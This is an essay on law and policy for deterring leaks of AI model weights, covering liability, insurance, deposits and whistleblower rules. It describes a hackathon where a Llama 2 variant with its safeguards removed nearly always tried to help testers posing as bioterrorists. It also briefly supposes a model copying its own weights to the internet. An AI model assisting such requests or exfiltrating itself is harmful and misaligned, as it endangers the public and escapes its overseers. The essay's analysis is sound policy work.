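American export rules generally treat technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The definition doesn't expressly require the owner's consent. An engineer who secretly sent controlled weights to one foreign buyer would have exported them without a licence, but one who posted them publicly could argue that they were now published. The government could reply that the upload was itself an unlicensed export and that publication came afterwards. Neither argument was tested before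 the department withdrew the rule. China's draft export controls leave the same question open.

Export rules are difficult to apply to theft for a different reason. Exporting something means sending it out of the country or releasing it to a foreign person. A thief who copies the weights to a server abroad has exported them, but the developer probably has not, because it sent nothing. The developer's position would be weaker if it had given a foreign contractor access without a licence and the contractor had then leaked the weights.

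If the developer exported the weights, the government wouldn't need to prove fault to impose a civil penalty. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted strict liability under an earlier export statute. The current maximum penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. Strict liability would be of limited help with a deniable leak, because the enforcer would still have to show that the developer, not a thief, had sent the file.

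No general replacement for the rule is publicly known. The department can still require licences by letter, as it did with Anthropic, but that letter does not cover leaks from other companies.

### Punishing careless custody

Under section 793(f) of Title 18, part of the US Espionage Act, anyone entrusted with national defence information can already go to prison for up to ten years if, through gross negligence, they let it leave its proper place of custody or allow someone to steal it. They face the same penalty if they know that it has been lost, stolen or improperly removed and don't promptly tell a superior.

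Neither offence requires proof that the custodian wanted anyone else to have the information. The reporting offence would be particularly useful after a leak of weights, because a manager who discovered that a copy was missing and did not report it would be guilty even if nobody ever learned who took it.

Prosecutors rarely use the section. In July 2016 James Comey, the FBI director, called Hillary Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" with classified emails but recommended no charges. The Justice Department's inspector general reported two years later that prosecutors had concluded from the statute's history that it required nearly deliberate conduct. Military courts have been less reluctant, and in 1995 one upheld the conviction of a Marine who had taken classified papers home in a gym bag.

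A similar crime for weights might meet the same resistance, since prosecutors may hesitate to seek prison for someone who meant no harm. If they required conduct that was nearly deliberate, the enforcer would again have to prove a state of mind. The existing statute would rarely apply to a commercial model, which is not normally defence information. A version for weights would also have to define their proper place of custody, perhaps by using the Code's register of devices and locations.

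### What adequate security could mean

"Adequate" and "grossly negligent" mean little without a standard for comparison. The best-known candidate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
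| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

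The Code doesn't mention these levels, but it lists RAND's report as relevant guidance and appears to borrow from it. Signatories must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which almost exactly matches SL3. They must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect, so a developer that expects state agencies to target it may need security beyond SL3.

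A regulator could use the security levels to distinguish misfortune from negligence. A developer at SL3 would have a good defence if it lost its weights to the kind of operation that SL5 is meant to stop, but not if a contractor took them on a portable drive, because SL3 is meant to protect against insiders.

Some developers have adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels to recommend protection for models with particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its own stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to copy, which would give staff time to notice.

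Most public evidence of how well such controls work comes from the companies themselves. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would take at least five years and help from national-security agencies. A law that required SL5 immediately would therefore put every leading developer in breach, whether or not its weights leaked.

### LLaMA and miqu under these rules

Both models would have fallen below the EU and California thresholds for training computation. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token. Meta trained the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, an eighteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The Llama 2 model that Mistral retrained to make miqu took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the retraining probably did not raise the total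 above either threshold. The discussion below assumes that the rules applied anyway.

Meta would probably have broken the Code's security commitments before anyone leaked LLaMA. It sent complete copies to outside researchers, whose machines it did not manage, so it couldn't have received an alert when a researcher copied the file. Meta could have argued that vetting and a licence were an adequate substitute. The senators thought the vetting had been minimal, and a regulator could have demanded the records to check.

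Meta knew of the leak by 6 March 2023, when it asked Hugging Face to remove the weights. Its first report would have been due by 11 March if the leak counted as exfiltration. The AI Office would then have had Meta's account of the chain of events almost three months before the senators sent their questions. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about $117 billion, so the maximum fine would have been about $3.5 billion.

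In California, Meta would have had nothing to report, because nobody is known to have died or been injured as a result of the leak. The state could have penalised Meta for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million per violation. Meta might have argued that weights it had already shared with thousands of researchers were no longer "unreleased", which the law doesn't define.

Mistral would have had similar trouble accounting for miqu, especially after Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly". The watermark would have counted in its favour if it distinguished one customer's copy from another's. Mistral might also have claimed the exemption for weaker models, since anyone could already download Mixtral. But miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most early tests, so the claim would probably have failed. Mistral had little revenue, which would have limited its European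 fine to €15 million and put it below California's threshold for penalties.

These security and reporting duties bind only the developer, so neither the person who posted each model nor the customer whose employee Mistral blamed would have broken them. Either might have breached a licence or contract, which is a matter for a private lawsuit. A crime of careless custody would apply to them more directly, since a recipient entrusted with the weights is also a custodian. A recipient who learned that his copy was on 4chan and told nobody could be guilty of failing to report it, even if someone else had posted it.

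Under the export rule, Meta's main problem would have been the copies it chose to send to researchers abroad. Each would have needed a licence or an exception, even if the researcher never passed it on. Once the torrent was public, Meta could have argued that LLaMA was "published" and that further exports needed no licence.

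## Whether liability for leaks closes the gap

Under the EU's security duty, a developer that protects its weights well and then secretly leaks them may pay nothing. Under a simpler rule, the developer would pay whenever its weights became public, whatever the cause. The enforcer would have to show whose model it was, but not why it leaked. If the penalty for a leak were as large as the penalty for an open release, the developer would gain nothing by passing off a deliberate release as a leak.

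Liability for leaks can deter a disguised release even if it is smaller than the fine for open release. Suppose a ban carries a $3 billion fine for open release, and any leak costs the developer $1 billion. A developer determined to put the weights out would save $2 billion by disguising the release as a leak. But a developer that would gain only $300 million from having its weights public has no reason to release them openly or leak them.

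### The 2023 proposal

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, proposed a rule of this kind after running a hackathon at MIT. Seventeen people posed as bioterrorists and questioned two versions of Llama 2 about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The version with its original safeguards usually refused, while the one a developer had tuned to answer anything nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained a complete plan in the one to three hours allowed, although one participant came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the model.

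The experiment shows how cheaply someone can strip a model's safeguards. It is weaker evidence of how much danger the model added, because it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that developers should pay for catastrophes that follow from the spread of their weights, even if someone else causes the harm. Their proposal has these main parts:

- The developer is liable whether it released the weights deliberately, let them out by accident, or lost them to an insider or an outside attacker.
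- Liability begins only above a threshold of deaths or economic damage that legislators would set.
- The catastrophe must have been foreseeable, which requires evidence that the risk was known.
- Legislators may cap the total, as the Price-Anderson Act does for American nuclear accidents.
- Developers must carry insurance for this liability or face severe criminal penalties.

A court applying this rule would ask what people knew about the model's dangers, but not whether anyone wanted the leak.

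However, a leak would cost the developer nothing until a catastrophe followed. Suppose a leak has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a developer with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. A $300 million gain from the leak would easily exceed that.

Compulsory insurance would help with open releases, because the developer would have to pay a higher premium before publishing a dangerous model. It would help less with deniable leaks, because a developer planning one would not tell its insurer and would pay only the lower premium for a model it claimed to be keeping private. A fixed charge for any leak avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a catastrophe follows.

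### What legislators have done since

No country is known to have adopted the proposal as of early December 2026. The EU's AI Act passed without rules on compensating victims, and the Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

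California has since barred defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. This could matter if a model copied its own weights to the internet. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under principles from product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm from defective products.

Product liability fits leaks poorly, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and a developer whose weights were stolen has done neither. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, have a similar limit because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it did not place the product on the market.

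Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. In his 2026 article, he finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

### The four elements of negligence

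A person suing for negligence must prove four things, which Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, set out. After a leak they would work as follows:

1. Duty: the developer owed the injured person reasonable care. American law generally recognises such a duty when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm.
2. Breach: the developer acted unreasonably, for example by letting contractors copy the weights to their own laptops.
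3. Causation: the breach caused the injury. If the thief got in through an unknown software flaw, the unguarded laptops made no difference.
4. Injury: the person suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

The fourth element prevents most claims over a leak that, like LLaMA's, is not known to have injured anyone. American courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss to narrow circumstances. If criminals used a leaked model to write convincing phishing messages, many victims might be unable to recover their money from the developer.

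Negligence law covers the ways LLaMA and miqu leaked. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted tester. A malicious insider at the tester steals the model and uses it to hurt people. If proper checks on the tester would have revealed the problem, the developer can be liable for trusting the wrong organisation.

Evidence that the leak was deliberate would still help the injured person in such a case, because American courts can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that acted with an evil motive or reckless indifference. But the injured person could win compensation without showing that anyone wanted the leak.

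### When a criminal's act breaks the chain

A developer could argue that the thief and the attacker, not its poor security, caused the harm. Lawyers call a later act that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability a superseding cause. A crime often counts as one, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, someone who carelessly leaves a bank vault open can still be liable for a robbery. The American Law Institute included this exception in section 449 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law.

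The closest precedent is *United States v. Stevens*, which Ramakrishnan cites. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after exposure to anthrax sent by mail. His widow claimed that the anthrax came from a government laboratory with poor security. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. The court did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless, and the government later settled the case for $2.5 million.

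A leak of weights usually involves more steps than a theft of anthrax. One person takes the file, another posts it, a third removes the safeguards, and a fourth uses the model in an attack years later. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often hold the owner of a stolen dangerous object responsible, at least when the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe. That rule would probably cover a developer whose own tests showed that the model could help make a biological weapon. A developer would have a better chance of avoiding liability if its leaked model helped someone write ordinary malware.

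### The argument for strict liability

Strict liability would remove the need to prove the second element, breach. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for applying it to advanced AI. According to Ramakrishnan's account of his work, Weil thinks negligence law has two weaknesses here. Liability for negligence depends on whether the developer should have taken some further precaution, and for some dangers no known precaution would have helped. Even when a developer was careless, the injured person may be unable to show that the particular carelessness caused the harm.

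Both problems could arise after a leak. If one of the most capable states stole the weights, a court might find that the developer had done everything it reasonably could. Or the enforcer might prove that the developer skipped background checks, but then learn that the thief had passed one.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts can be more flexible than this. They sometimes find that an activity was too dangerous to carry on, so a court could decide that a company was negligent to create a model it couldn't protect. Courts also require less proof of causation when a defendant's carelessness made a particular kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. A developer that removed its limits on copying would struggle to argue that removing them played no part in a leak by copying.

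His main objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful activities. A developer receives only part of its model's benefit to society, so making it pay for all the harm may lead it to withhold valuable services. This objection is weaker for leaks than for harm from customers' use of a model, because a company can lock up the weights and still sell access.

It still has some force when developers share weights with researchers. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.1 per cent, and a $1 billion charge would cost the developer $1 million a year on average. With 4,000 recipients, as LLaMA may have had, the chance is 33 per cent and the average cost is $330 million a year. Such a charge would therefore have ended Meta's programme in that form, including the safety research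 it supported.

Ramakrishnan does not discuss a developer that wants its weights to leak, but that possibility is a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence. Under negligence, such a developer can avoid liability by making the leak look like a theft that nobody could have prevented. Under strict liability, it would be liable even if the theft were real and unpreventable.

### A worked example

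Suppose, using invented figures, that the law charges a developer $1 billion whenever the weights of a covered model become public without permission. A large firm that would gain $300 million from staging a leak would lose $700 million after paying the charge, so it has no reason to stage one. The charge would deter the firm even if the enforcer collected it in only a third of cases. If the law instead required proof of intent, and enforcement succeeded in a fifth of cases, the penalty would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter the firm.

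An honest firm with a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft would pay $20 million a year on average. If it could halve that risk by spending $5 million a year on security, its expected payments would fall by $10 million, leaving it $5 million better off. Halving the risk again would save only another $5 million a year, so the firm would do so only if the extra security cost less than that.

These incentives weaken when a firm can't pay the full charge. In the table, the gain from a staged leak is assumed to go somewhere the enforcer can't reach, such as the owners' bank accounts.

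| Assets the enforcer can reach | Most the firm can lose | Does the charge deter a staged leak? | Yearly saving from halving the theft risk | Is it worth spending $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1 billion | Yes | $10 million | Yes |
| $400 million | $400 million | Yes | $4 million | No |
| $200 million | $200 million | No | $2 million | No |

This result depends on the gain going to someone other than the firm. If the smallest firm kept the $300 million, the enforcer could take that too, leaving the firm with nothing instead of its original $200 million, and the charge would deter it. So a firm with few assets is most dangerous when someone else benefits from the leak, such as a parent company, an investor or a government.

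### Firms and people that cannot pay

A person who can't pay for the harm they may cause has too little reason to avoid it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. It also affects very large firms if liability covers the full cost of a catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability in this situation, giving the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible loss of $200 billion. A basic safety programme costing $10 million leaves a 1 per cent risk, while an advanced one costing $50 million leaves 0.5 per cent.

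Under strict liability, moving to the advanced programme would cost the developer $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected payments, although the move would reduce expected harm to society by $1 billion. Under negligence, the developer might escape liability if a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then save $50 million, which is more than the $40 million cost of the move.

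This advantage has limits. The example also includes a $200 million programme that cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage that programme too, but saving $50 million in expected payments would not justify spending $190 million more than the basic programme costs. Negligence also excuses firms that took care, and a developer staging a leak would try to use that excuse.

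A legislature could instead deal with the lack of assets directly, by requiring developers to set aside money or buy insurance before they train a covered model. It could also make directors pay personally in some cases. Ramakrishnan suggests this for catastrophes at companies that failed to employ independent investigators. Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays while it still can. A fixed charge for leaks has a similar effect, because the enforcer collects it before the worst harm occurs.

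Financial liability would not deter an engineer who has $100,000 in savings and posts the weights out of conviction. A university or small contractor that received a copy would be hardly more able to pay $1 billion. Making the developer pay for leaks by its staff and recipients gives it a reason to choose recipients carefully and keep the weights on its own machines, but deterring the leakers themselves still requires the threat of prison, dismissal or exclusion from the field.

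A developer that already expects bankruptcy may also become more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing an enormous claim might rush out an even riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. After a major leak, an enforcer would therefore need to watch the developer's other models as well as collect what it owes.

### Harm that nobody can trace to one model

Suppose an attacker downloads a model, uses it to plan a cyberattack, and then deletes the model. A developer can keep records of requests when customers use a closed model through its service, but nobody keeps such records for a copy on a private computer. As Ramakrishnan points out, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, even though it is riskier.

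American courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs with similar problems. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't identify which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. But the drug was essentially the same whoever made it, while AI models differ in what they can do. Download counts would also be a poor guide to which of several leaked or openly released models a criminal used.

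If the charge is for the leak itself, the enforcer can examine the published file with fingerprint tests and doesn't have to link it to any later crime. The amount is then hard to set, because a leak may do little harm if an equally capable model is already available to everyone, and a great deal if it is not. A fixed charge of $1 billion would be far too high in some cases and too low in others, although a legislature could vary it with the model's measured capabilities.

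### Charging the victim of a theft

Strict liability would sometimes make a company pay after a foreign intelligence service had stolen its model weights. If 20 honest firms each had a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft followed by publication, one of them would have to pay about every five years.

The usual defence of such a rule is that a company that creates a serious danger for profit should pay for the resulting harm. Gopal and colleagues compare AI developers to the owners of nuclear plants, who they say pay for damage regardless of fault. That argument is easier to accept for compensation than for punishment. The law could treat the payment as a charge, with no finding of wrongdoing, but the company's investors would lose the same amount of money.

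A discount for good security would be fairer, and it need not weaken deterrence. If a developer that met a demanding standard paid $500 million instead of $1 billion, staging a leak would still cost more than the $300 million gain. But under a complete exemption, a developer with excellent security could stage a leak without paying anything.

Like a fine, the charge could make theft more attractive to a rival. A criminal group could also threaten to publish stolen weights unless the developer paid a ransom, and the developer might rationally pay almost as much as the charge. A law could forbid paying and require developers to report the threat, but a frightened developer might still pay secretly. This is a disadvantage compared with rules based on fault.

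### The incentive to hide a leak

A developer that would be liable for a leak has good reason not to look for one. Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem with dangerous products generally, where a company that investigates a risk may create evidence for the people who later sue it. He thinks strict liability makes this worse in one respect, because a plaintiff may then need only evidence that the product caused harm.

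A leak is hard to hide when a famous model spreads through a popular torrent. But if the weights turn up on an obscure site under a different name, and only the developer recognises them, it could say nothing and hope that nobody runs a test that would identify them.

The law could charge developers less for leaks they report promptly. If the charge were $600 million for a leak the developer reported promptly and $2 billion for one that somebody else identified, staying silent would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below 30 per cent. The lower charge would still exceed the $300 million gain from a staged leak. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar scheme for AI accidents, with extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose the harm they have caused. An enforcer that regularly searched for leaked models would strengthen both schemes.

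### States beyond the courts

A government that wants a leak can ignore many of these incentives. Courts in one country usually can't order another state to pay, except in certain cases, such as disputes over commercial activity. A private foreign developer has no such immunity, but courts in its home country may refuse to enforce a judgment against it. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that legal scholars and institutions have not yet adequately worked out who should pay for AI harm that crosses borders.

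A country with a large market could still require financial security in advance. For example, it could let a foreign developer sell access to its models only if the developer deposited $1 billion with a local bank or had an insurer guarantee the money. This would put pressure on a company that needed foreign customers, but not on a military laboratory or a company whose government had promised to repay it. A state that saw strategic value in the leak might consider $1 billion a low price.

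Even if the enforcer collects the charge in full, people can go on using the leaked weights. The money can only pay for things like repairs to vulnerable software, stocks of medicine and compensation for the injured. The charge is therefore most valuable for making developers take precautions before a leak. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about tort law as a whole, and says that regulators need the power to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

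### What insurance changes

Insurance can provide money that a small developer doesn't have. Gopal and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for dangerous models, which would encourage developers to have outsiders test their models. Insurers could also offer lower premiums for better security. In the worked example, halving the risk of theft would cut the fair premium for covering the full $1 billion from $20 million to $10 million a year, so even the firm with $200 million in assets would gain by spending $5 million on security.

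But insurance can bring back the problem that strict liability was meant to solve, because the scheme would again depend on proving that someone decided to leak the weights. A developer with full cover could stage a leak, let its insurer pay the $1 billion and keep the $300 million. If the insurer could prove intent and refuse to pay in 20 per cent of cases, the developer's expected loss would be $200 million plus any rise in its later premiums.

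One solution is to make the developer itself pay the first $400 million of the charge. A staged leak would then cost the developer more than it gained, even if nobody discovered the plan. A developer without that much money would have to deposit it beforehand.

Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, and California's insurance code frees insurers from paying for losses caused by the policyholder's wilful act. This wording could cause disputes after a leak, because a manager who secretly approved the publication of the weights may have intended the leak but not a cyberattack that followed. A policy written for leaks would need to expressly exclude deliberate publication.

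Such an exclusion gives the insurer a strong reason to investigate. If its share of the charge was $600 million, a 5 per cent chance of proving that the developer had staged the leak would justify spending up to $30 million on the inquiry. A policy can require the developer to cooperate and hand over records, and in a civil dispute the insurer would normally have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. The law should still require the insurer to pay first, and let it recover the money from the developer afterwards. Otherwise, people injured by a deliberate leak could receive less than those injured by an accidental one.

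Developers might not be able to buy enough insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) considers AI systems both as targets of cyberattacks and as tools for them, and a single leak could involve both. A policy that covers the developer's own losses from a break-in may not cover attacks that strangers later carry out with the model. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model can be misused in such varied ways that misuse is difficult to insure against.

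Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance, which would rule out claims based on almost any use or development of AI. It is unclear how many policies contain such terms, or whether any insurer sells cover designed for leaked weights. If a law made insurance compulsory and nobody would sell it, the law would in effect ban the development of the models it covered. The government could avoid this by acting as the insurer, or by making developers share large losses, as owners of American nuclear reactors do under the Price-Anderson Act.

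### Which actors a charge would deter

| Actor | Does a charge for any leak close the gap? |
|---|---|
| Large developer with assets within reach | Yes, if the part it pays itself is greater than its gain |
| Small developer or shell company | Only if it has to deposit money beforehand |
| Employee, researcher or contractor acting alone | No, but the developer has more reason to supervise them |
| Outside thief | No, and the charge may give a rival or blackmailer a further motive |
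| Foreign developer | Only if it needs access to a market that the enforcer controls |
| State laboratory, or a firm that a state will repay | No |

Even for a large developer, the enforcer has to guess how much a leak would be worth to the company. The $300 million in the example is invented, and the real gain could include weaker rivals, new users for the company's other products or influence over technical standards. A company that valued those at $2 billion would still gain from a leak after paying a $1 billion charge. A much higher charge would deter more of these companies, but honest developers whose models were stolen would also have to pay it.

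## Choosing a rule that deniability cannot defeat

A charge for any leak also falls on companies that were robbed, so a legislator may prefer another rule. To compare the options, suppose again that a developer would gain $300 million from a staged leak, that the charge for a leak is $1 billion, and that the fine for open release is $3 billion.

### One penalty for leaks and open releases

The simplest rule would fine a developer $3 billion whenever the weights of a covered model became public, whether it had published them or lost them, so the developer could not avoid the fine by staging a theft. The enforcer would need only a fingerprint match and proof that the file was public.

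An honest developer with a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft would face an expected cost of $60 million a year under a $3 billion charge, compared with $20 million under the $1 billion charge. The higher charge would change the decisions only of developers that stood to gain between $1 billion and $3 billion from a leak, since the lower charge already deters those that would gain less. If few developers fall in that range, the extra burden on honest developers is hard to justify.

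Sport has long used a rule like this. An athlete who fails a drug test at an event loses the result, whatever the reason. Alain Baxter, a British skier, lost his bronze medal from the 2002 Winter Olympics after using an American nasal inhaler that had different ingredients from the British version. The arbitrators accepted that he had not meant to cheat. The rule has not ended doping. Based on an anonymous survey at the 2011 world athletics championships, an estimated 44 per cent of athletes had doped in the past year, while tests typically catch 1 or 2 per cent. Most leaks would be easier to detect than doping, because a file has to be public to count as a leak.

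### A presumption of release

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law would treat a leak as an open release unless the developer showed otherwise. The developer would have to produce access and transfer logs from before the leak, ideally with copies kept by a third party. An independent auditor would also have to conclude that the weights had probably got out without the leadership's help.

This puts the burden on the party that has the records, and a developer that never kept logs would lose the case.

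An auditor who arrives after a leak sees only what the developer has kept. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government auditors inside AI companies, much as the US nuclear regulator places inspectors at power plants. An auditor already working there might know that a manager had loosened a control the week before the leak.

The UK's Bribery Act, in force since 2011, is a partial precedent for a presumption of release. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. But the prosecutor must first prove that a bribe took place, whereas a presumption of release could apply when nobody working for the developer had done anything wrong. Few companies have tested the adequate-procedures defence in court. A jury convicted Skansen, a small refurbishment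 firm, in 2018 even though it had reported its own bribes. Larger companies have usually settled, as Rolls-Royce did in 2017 for about £497 million.

That is the main objection to it, and it could be serious. Suppose, for illustration, that one leak in ten is deliberate, and that 80 per cent of innocent developers but only 20 per cent of guilty ones could rebut the presumption. Out of 1,000 leaks, the enforcer would punish 80 guilty developers and 180 innocent ones. If better logs let 95 per cent of innocent developers clear themselves, it would punish only 45 innocent ones. A legislature should therefore require good logs for some time before it introduces the presumption.

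Human rights law permits some presumptions of guilt. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French customs law presumed him responsible because he possessed it. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but held that such presumptions must stay within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence. Under that test, a fine that a developer can contest with its own records is easier to defend than a prison sentence for its chief executive.

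A careful developer could still cheat by asking a trusted recipient to post the file. The developer's logs would show an ordinary, authorised transfer. A mark in the leaked copy would identify the recipient, but without asymmetric fingerprinting the developer could have made that copy itself.

### Limits on who may hold copies

The law could require a licence to hold a covered model's weights, cap the number of copies and require a different mark in each. Possession without a licence would be an offence, so the enforcer could act against a holder without finding out where the copy came from. An organisation's leaders could still arrange a leak, but these limits would leave them fewer people to blame for it.

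Technology may eventually help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that would protect the weights and could help countries verify commitments about access to a model. But securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Smallpox is the best-known case of such limits. Dozens of laboratories still held the virus in the 1970s. In 1978 an infection at the University of Birmingham killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer, and the World Health Organization then pressed laboratories to destroy or hand over their stocks. Since 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have been allowed to keep the virus, and no outbreak has followed. But in 2014 American government scientists found six forgotten vials in a storage room near Washington. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet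 weapons programme who defected in 1992, said the Soviet Union had turned the virus into a weapon. The limits reduced the number of places the virus could escape from, but did not control what an authorised holder did with it.

Researchers would lose the most. Having the weights allowed a Stanford team to fine-tune LLaMA's smallest version to follow instructions, for less than $600 and within three weeks of the model's announcement. Researchers could instead work on the developer's servers, an option the senators asked Meta about, but the developer could then watch their experiments and exclude its critics.

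A public body could reduce that problem by deciding who gets access. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might in future be released only to verified users. *Policy approaches*, from the US government agency NTIA, considers a staged system in which officials approve a model's licence before its weights are released. Either arrangement would be slower than Meta's, and each copy sent out could still be leaked.

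### Lower penalties for those who report first

Reducing the penalty when a developer reports a leak promptly makes it less likely to hide one. Early warning lets investigators secure the logs, hosting sites remove copies and likely targets improve their defences, although it can't recall the weights. The enforcer needs evidence of when the developer learned of the leak, which is a narrower question than whether the developer wanted it to happen.

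The precedent is leniency for cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, if it meets conditions such as full cooperation. Applications rose from about one a year to roughly one a month. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels increased after the change and then fell below their earlier level, which is what we would expect if leniency first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones.

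Leniency works against cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that stages a leak alone has no partner who might confess. The law could create the same fear by offering leniency separately to the managers, engineers, recipients and customers who took part. The 1993 policy excluded a cartel's leader or originator, and a rule on leaks should likewise exclude whoever ordered the leak.

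The discounted penalty must still exceed the gain from a leak, or a developer could profit by posting its own weights and promptly reporting a theft. Restricting the discount to accidental leaks would not help, because the enforcer would again have to prove intent.

### A deposit that the developer loses after any leak

The law could require a developer to deposit money with a bank or public body before training a covered model. The developer would get the money back after deleting the weights, or once the law allowed their release. If the weights leaked before then, the enforcer would keep the deposit. The enforcer would need to show only whose model it was, and would not have to pursue a bankrupt or foreign company.

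Customers and researchers could post deposits too, and the party whose mark is in the leaked file would lose its deposit. That would give them a reason to guard their copies, but it would also give a dishonest developer another reason to leak a customer's copy.

Oil and gas drilling shows both the benefits of requiring a deposit and a common way it fails. In the early 2000s Texas required many producers to post bonds or other security against the cost of cleaning up their wells. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that environmental results improved substantially among small firms, and that most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records. On federal land, however, the US Government Accountability Office reported the same year that bonds averaged only $2,122 per well, while restoring a well site typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000. A legislature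 that set the deposit for a model too low would repeat that mistake.

The Texas result also supports the complaint that such rules favour large firms. A $1 billion deposit that earned 4 per cent interest would cost a developer $80 million a year if its capital cost 12 per cent. The largest AI companies could absorb that, but many start-ups could not raise the deposit. Pooling deposits weakens the rule, because if ten firms each contributed $100 million to a shared fund, one that staged a leak would lose only $100 million of its own money and gain $300 million.

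Varying the deposit with the model's danger would help some smaller firms. The enforcer could return the deposit once an equally capable model was lawfully public. Leaked models shouldn't count, or a firm could recover its deposit by leaking a rival's weights.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

A deniable leak has at least one witness, because someone in charge must have wanted or knowingly allowed it. Rewards and protection are meant to get that person, or a colleague who saw a message, to tell the enforcer. This option can therefore reveal who decided on the leak, which the other options mostly don't try to establish.

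Suppose five people know about a planned leak and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 41 per cent. If a report always led to a penalty, deterring a leak with a $300 million gain would take a penalty of about $733 million, compared with $1.5 billion at a 20 per cent chance of proof. Leaders could reduce the chance of a report by telling fewer people.

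The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. These figures don't show whether those people would have come forward without the money. A 2010 study of corporate fraud by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales provides better evidence. It found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in American healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, and 14 per cent in other industries.

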